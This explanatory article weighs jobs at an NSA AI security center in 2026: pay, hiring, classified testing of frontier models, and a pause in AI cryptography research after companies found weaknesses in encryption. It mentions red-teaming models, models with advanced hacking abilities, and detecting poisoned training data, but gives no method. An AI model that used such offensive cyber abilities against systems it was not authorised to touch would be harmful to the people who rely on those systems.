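Suppose a student who will finish a computer science degree in May applies to the AI Engineer notice on 10 February. The student qualifies at entry level with no experience and can expect at least $87,362. If the process takes the average time, the job will start between August and the following February, three to nine months after graduation, so it would be sensible to take other work in the meantime. After three years in the job, the new engineer would have the experience the NSA requires of outside applicants at the full performance level, where pay starts at $105,262.

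The second applicant is a machine learning engineer with a bachelor's degree in computer science and eight years' experience. That is enough for the senior level but a year short of expert. With a master's degree, the engineer would qualify as an expert after eight years, provided they had led a project team. Published pay runs from $132,751 to $197,200. This applicant could also answer the notice that names the center, if the degree included enough mathematics. Hiring can take up to a year and is followed by a two-year trial period, so the engineer might not know whether the job is permanent until three years after applying.

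Lower pay is a bigger drawback for the engineer than for the graduate. Leading AI companies generally pay experienced engineers well above $197,200, often with much of it in shares. If this engineer earns $300,000 now, moving to the NSA would cost at least $102,800 a year, and $167,249 if the offer were at the bottom of the senior range. Over the trial period, the loss would be between about $206,000 and $334,000, before counting any shares. The graduate might also find better-paid work, but would give up less by training at Fort Meade for a few years first.

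Pay at contractors varies by contract, and a clearance usually raises it because an employer can put a cleared person to work at once. An engineer who wants to stay close to the NSA's work may therefore earn more at a contractor than at the agency, but would wear a contractor's green badge instead of being an NSA employee.

### Staff cuts, then a hiring drive

The U.S. Army reported that in 2023 the NSA was in the middle of its largest hiring surge in three decades and aimed to hire more than 3,000 people that year. But the agency shed around 2,000 people in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025), published that December. Some were fired, some left by choice, and others took deferred resignation, in which employees agree to leave early and the government keeps paying them for a set period.

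Matishak gives a slightly higher figure of about 2,100 people, or 8% of the workforce, which implies a total of about 26,000. A 2024 document on the State of Maryland's website puts the NSA at around 39,000 civilian and military employees, which would make 2,100 only about 5%. The 8% most likely leaves out military personnel, whom the cuts didn't target. The true total is classified, so neither workforce figure is certain. There is no public figure for the center's own losses.

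In August 2026 the agency invited former members of its elite hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, to a reunion at Fort Meade that included a pitch to return. "They are begging people to come back, especially leaders," a former official told the *Washington Post*, according to *Trump’s Spy Agency ‘Begging’ Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul* (Francis, 2026). In early November Intelligence Online's *En parallèle de sa réorganisation, la NSA relance ses embauches* (2026) reported that a recruitment campaign was under way.

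This is probably good news for applicants with rare skills. But the reunion was for hackers who break into foreign networks, and the quotation is mostly about managers, so neither is direct evidence of openings in AI security. The agency also went from record hiring to record cuts in about two years.

### The hiring measures of June 2026

Both of Trump's June directives include steps to bring in technical staff. In section 2(f) of Executive Order 14409, the White House gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) until 1 August to expand the route for cybersecurity specialists into the US Tech Force, which recruits early-career technologists for two-year terms across the government. OPM unveiled the program in December 2025, and its cybersecurity recruiting includes CyberCorps scholars, according to MeriTalk. Nextgov/FCW's *OPM seeks cybersecurity talent to join Tech Force* (2026) reports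 that OPM first aimed for a cohort of 1,000, after the administration had pushed out more than 19,500 technology workers.

The order expanded an existing program. OPM had opened the cybersecurity role in April, two months before Trump signed the order. At the end of June, the Pentagon started its own branch, "War Force", in partnership with OPM (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). War Force is more likely than OPM's program to lead to the NSA, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon.

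An OPM table of government-wide hiring actions lists 911 Tech Force candidates for three roles, with 431 for software engineer, 271 for IT project manager and 209 for data analyst. These are candidates rather than hires, and the table doesn't show anyone going to the NSA. LawAI's *US Tech Force*, an analysis from a legal research group, identifies two bottlenecks: security clearances are slow, and OPM recruits the fellows while individual agencies have to hire and pay for them. Both would apply fully at the NSA. If clearance took a year and counted against a two-year term, the recruit would have only one year left for classified work.

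Section 5(a) of NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, directs agencies to "utilize" special hiring and pay authorities to recruit AI talent faster. That wording covers powers agencies already have and creates no new ones. The section may change less at the NSA than elsewhere, because the agency already hires outside the ordinary civil service system. The data scientist notice online in August, two months after the memorandum, had the same $197,200 pay ceiling as the February notice for AI engineers. This is only weak evidence that pay hasn't changed, since the NSA could offer more in individual cases without advertising it.

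Section 5(b) makes the more novel proposal, an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people outside government who would help when needed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes its members as "top non-governmental experts". A reserve would be attractive to the engineer on $300,000 because it might allow some national security work without giving up the private salary. OPM only had to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve by 3 October, which it could do without enrolling anyone.

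Small Wars Journal calls the reserve "novel and untested" and predicts problems with clearance times, private-sector pay and conflicts over intellectual property. The intellectual property conflicts may be the hardest to solve, because a reservist who spends a month studying one company's unreleased model can't forget what they learned when they go back to work for its competitor.

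## What reporters, critics and former staff say about the work

Reporters wrote a lot about AI at the NSA in 2026, but mostly about the agency as a whole. One exception is a Politico story relayed in The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. Three people familiar with the effort told Politico that General Rudd had set up a task force to get commercial AI models onto the most highly classified networks of the Pentagon and the NSA. Rudd runs both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks. A Cyber Command officer was to lead the task force, and the center was to provide most of the technical expertise. Some of the center's staff were therefore due to help judge whether a model from OpenAI or Google can run safely on secret systems, which is very different work from writing guidance for contractors.

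### Model testing since June

Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a May *Washington Post* report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, were at odds over who should evaluate AI models. Trump then signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA director a leading role.

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the deadline of 1 August, but the White House didn't publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself is unclassified, though its benchmarks and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops a company from sharing models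 with foreign governments. The last question affects American allies. In April, *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reported that the NSA's British counterparts had access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, through Britain's AI Security Institute.

On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." He was speaking for the whole agency. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that "access" could mean using a model through a company's own service, running a copy inside a government network, or receiving it for security tests. Kosiba didn't name the companies or say whether any of them had provided an unreleased model. The White House had told developers that the testing program would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download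 and modify. The NSA can download those too, but only after release, when it is too late to delay them.

The boldest claims appeared on 6 December in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). VandeHei wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased ones. He named no models, gave no source for either claim, and was writing about the NSA and the administration, not the center.

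Two public cases from June loosely fit the description. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Sy and Hudgins, reporting for PBS, described the government as forcing Anthropic to disable its new model. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that the administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July, 12 days after the limited preview began.

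Neither case shows that the NSA's tests stopped a model. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, and OpenAI attributed the request only to "the U.S. government". Both cases also came before the August deadline for the classified benchmarks. VandeHei may be counting these cases, or may know of others.

### The encryption episode of 2026

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve, such as finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number. Anyone who finds a good enough shortcut can read the messages. Post-quantum cryptography uses different problems, which its designers chose to resist future quantum computers.

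According to VandeHei, at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. These private conversations had been going on since the summer. Anthropic (2026) confirmed part of this in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, which said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the government.

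The *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Two unnamed sources then told Reuters that Google had paused too, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei was less sure that all the companies had complied. The NSA did not respond to Reuters, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to confirming the arrangement when he said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do code-breaking research.

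On 2 December, in a joint statement with the National Cyber Director and CISA, the NSA publicly acknowledged that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies judged that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. That wording does not rule out a limited threat now or a widespread one later.

The NSA told owners and vendors of National Security Systems to list their vulnerable algorithms and make it easy to switch to new ones. It said this was urgent because adversaries already collect encrypted data to unlock later. Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agency named no companies or algorithms.

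The timing caused some confusion because Anthropic had just disclosed a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers judged that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses they had reported privately were unrelated to this work and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, so the advice to move to those standards still makes sense.

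The NSA is now considering tighter rules, Reuters' sources said. It might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit what commercial users can do, and demand to see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the research anyway.

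VandeHei describes a different fear among intelligence officials, that China could steal the American results. A pause leaves less to steal, but it doesn't slow Chinese laboratories' own research. Its main benefit is time to replace the vulnerable encryption, and that time may be too short. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing it in their critical systems first and in the rest of their systems in the first half of 2027. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, Chinese developers could reach the same ability by about March.

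### The case for working there

Supporters of the NSA's role argue that it has the right staff. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff both to red-team the top models and to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. The claim is less convincing for red-teaming than for encryption, since CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-deployment evaluations, including some of models that were never released, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

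Early access to models is a better argument for working at the NSA. The agency was using Mythos by April, and few others could. In June, Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reported that 150 "key players" in cyber defense had the preview. By August, according to Defense One, current and former officials had told the *New York Times* that the agency used the model to test the defenses of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A security engineer at an ordinary company gets neither the model nor those targets. The NSA can also compare what it finds with its own intelligence on foreign hackers.

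This access depends on politics, though. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost Mythos 5 because of the administration's own export dispute with Anthropic.

The last argument is that the work can influence how companies release models. If an engineer writes a cyber benchmark and a new model passes its threshold, the developer may show the model to the government before releasing it and give defenders time to patch their systems. Few technical jobs have that much effect on what a leading company does. However, the engineer would have this influence only through the NSA director, and no public order assigns the benchmark to the center.

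Charles Moore, a retired general who was deputy commander of Cyber Command, told Politico that Rudd's task force was necessary. He said AI tools are becoming essential for detecting threats, deciding which vulnerabilities matter most, and making decisions faster in both attack and defense. Moore is well placed to explain why the military wants the technology, but his post was at Cyber Command, and he was not describing what it's like to work at the center.

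### Objections and replies

Critics on the left and right have called the model-testing scheme licensing under another name. The progressive Center for American Progress argues that by punishing Anthropic, the government taught OpenAI to comply. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Both positions are at odds with the order, which bans mandatory licensing. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, made a narrower complaint that is harder to answer. A company that declines the program still can't refuse the label "covered frontier model", which the NSA assigns using a classified benchmark that the company "can't see or contest", Breaking Defense reported.

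David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, replied that a 30-day window, cut from 90 in an earlier draft, lets companies take part without delaying their releases. A writer at Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. But courts can step in only if someone brings a challenge, and a company that depends on government goodwill may prefer to wait 12 days rather than bring one.

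The reasons for keeping the benchmarks secret don't apply to the framework, which is unclassified. Someone who joins the NSA to test models may have to apply rules the public can't read.

Another objection is that the NSA both attacks and defends networks. Defending them means getting flaws fixed, but the agency may want to keep a flaw secret so it can use it against foreign networks. In 2017 hackers leaked an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows, and other attackers used it in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals. The proposal to give the NSA a first look at cryptographic findings would worsen this conflict, since its codebreakers could learn about a weakness before the people who rely on the code.

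The usual reply is that people who know how to break into systems are better at defending them. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) before his confirmation, Rudd promised to keep "a strategic balance between the distinct roles". The December warning is better evidence than his promise, because the NSA could have kept quiet and exploited the weaknesses. VandeHei says it warned the public sooner than the companies expected. However, outsiders cannot know what else it has kept back.

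Surveillance may be the deciding issue for some applicants. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to make tasks that take days or weeks go "much faster". According to the Brennan Center, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company refused to drop contract limits on using its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

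Kosiba answers that a human will always "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complies with the law. This gets harder to believe as the volume of work grows. If a model does in an hour what took an analyst two weeks, the checking must also speed up or it becomes the bottleneck. The center's public remit is cybersecurity, not interception, as an applicant might point out. But if its staff help put AI models onto the NSA's secret networks, as Politico reported, some of their work may well support the analysts who intercept communications.

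Other critics think the scheme is too weak because developers can refuse to take part and it doesn't cover open-weight models. The Brennan Center also asks what happens if the 30 days run out before the government has finished testing, or while it still disagrees with the developer about a fix; on paper, the developer can go ahead.

The reply is that companies have so far done what the government asked. OpenAI limited its launch, and three rivals reportedly stopped valuable research without any published order. This compliance makes the scheme stronger than it looks, but pointing to it concedes much of what the licensing critics say. Open-weight models remain the main gap, because pressure on American companies will not delay downloads of Chinese models.

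### What secrecy costs an employee

People who take a job with access to classified information accept a lifelong duty of prepublication review, which means they must submit writing or talks about their work for approval. The leading court case involved Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from the book, although the government had not claimed that it contained classified information.

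Suppose an engineer leaves the center after four years and writes a paper on detecting poisoned training data, using only public sources. If the paper draws on work done at the agency, the engineer still has to submit it to the agency for review, and the conference won't extend its deadline to wait. If the method resembles a classified one, the agency's reviewers may ask for cuts that the engineer can't explain to a co-author. This would matter more to a researcher who expects to return to a university than to an engineer whose next employer mostly cares about the clearance.

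Employees can show little of their work. The center's public guidance has no personal bylines, and someone who writes a classified benchmark can't put it in a portfolio. References can confirm that someone was good at the job without describing what they did. A few years of this may do little harm to a senior person with a reputation, but it is riskier for a new graduate who wants to become known as a researcher.

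Employees can discuss published research with people outside the agency, but they tend to receive information rather than share it. A researcher who describes a new attack to them may get no hint that the NSA has already seen it, or that it doesn't work. Errors can also last longer when so few people are allowed to check the work.

The secrecy can also affect people who never joined. One of Reuters' sources said the government could classify the work of some foreign cryptographers at AI companies in a way that would cut off their own access to it.

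Because the work is secret, former staff must either clear what they write about it or speak anonymously. The public therefore hears mostly from retired generals and from anonymous sources whose motives it can't judge. The former NSA officials who spoke to reporters about the 2026 reorganization discussed management and recruitment, which are safer subjects than AI security projects.

### Other employers

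| Employer | Access | Authority | Freedom to publish | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The center | Threat intelligence; NSA access to some restricted models | Advises; the NSA director sets the threshold for covered models | Unsigned guidance; lifelong review | No product to sell, but part of a military and spy agency |
| CAISI | Unreleased models, under voluntary agreements | No power of its own over releases | Published evaluations, until a reported pause in June 2026 | Civilian, but answers to the White House |
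| AI company security team | The company's own models, including their weights | Can fix a model or argue for holding it back | Whatever the company allows | Depends on the company's commercial interests |
| Defense contractor | Whatever the contract covers | Little beyond the contract | Client's approval, plus review for classified work | Depends on the client |

CAISI is the closest alternative for someone who wants to test models for the government. It has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, when it was the AI Safety Institute, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But Congress has not written CAISI's responsibilities into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, so an administration can easily shrink them.

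That seems to have happened in June, when news spread that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Amrith Ramkumar's *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (*Wall Street Journal*, 9 June 2026) is the original report, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes it. Unnamed sources told the *Journal* that officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. The reported pause is milder than the permanent ban some retellings suggest, and CAISI was to keep testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

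In a letter of 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and Trump's science adviser to let CAISI publish as much as possible. The senator cited the *Journal* article in a footnote, so the letter shows concern in Congress but does not independently confirm the article. CAISI did help write the October guidance on AI incidents, but that guidance does not assess a particular model.

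Company teams have the best access to the models. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found the encryption weaknesses, and the NSA learned of them from the companies. Company researchers can normally publish more than NSA staff can, though the pause shows the government can restrict them too when the subject is sensitive enough. They also have to deal with their employer's wish to release products. The center's staff don't have that problem, but they aren't free of politics. The Brennan Center describes a "politically motivated purge" of the NSA's leadership in 2025.

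Contractors are harder to generalize about. One may work beside NSA staff on the same classified system while another writes compliance documents, so a candidate learns more by asking about the specific contract than about the company.

### Where the reporting is thin

The pause in cryptography research is the best supported of the secret events. The Information, the *New York Times*, Reuters and Axios all reported on it within a week, and the companies' statement describes close consultation with the government. The four outlets may have shared some sources, so their reports may not be independent.

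The details are less well supported, because only one of Reuters' two sources dated Anthropic's pause to October, and the estimate that it had set the company back nearly two months also came from one source. The sources told Reuters that the standstill frustrated AI researchers and cryptographers. Anyone who shares that frustration has a reason to emphasize the pause's drawbacks over what it protects.

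VandeHei's statement about rejected models is even less well supported, because readers can't tell whether it came from one official, several companies or his own reading of events. Settling the matter would take a named model or a developer willing to talk. Politico's report on the task force is better supported, with three sources, but they described an internal email about a plan. The report is good evidence that Rudd meant to use the center's experts, but much weaker evidence of what those experts have done since.
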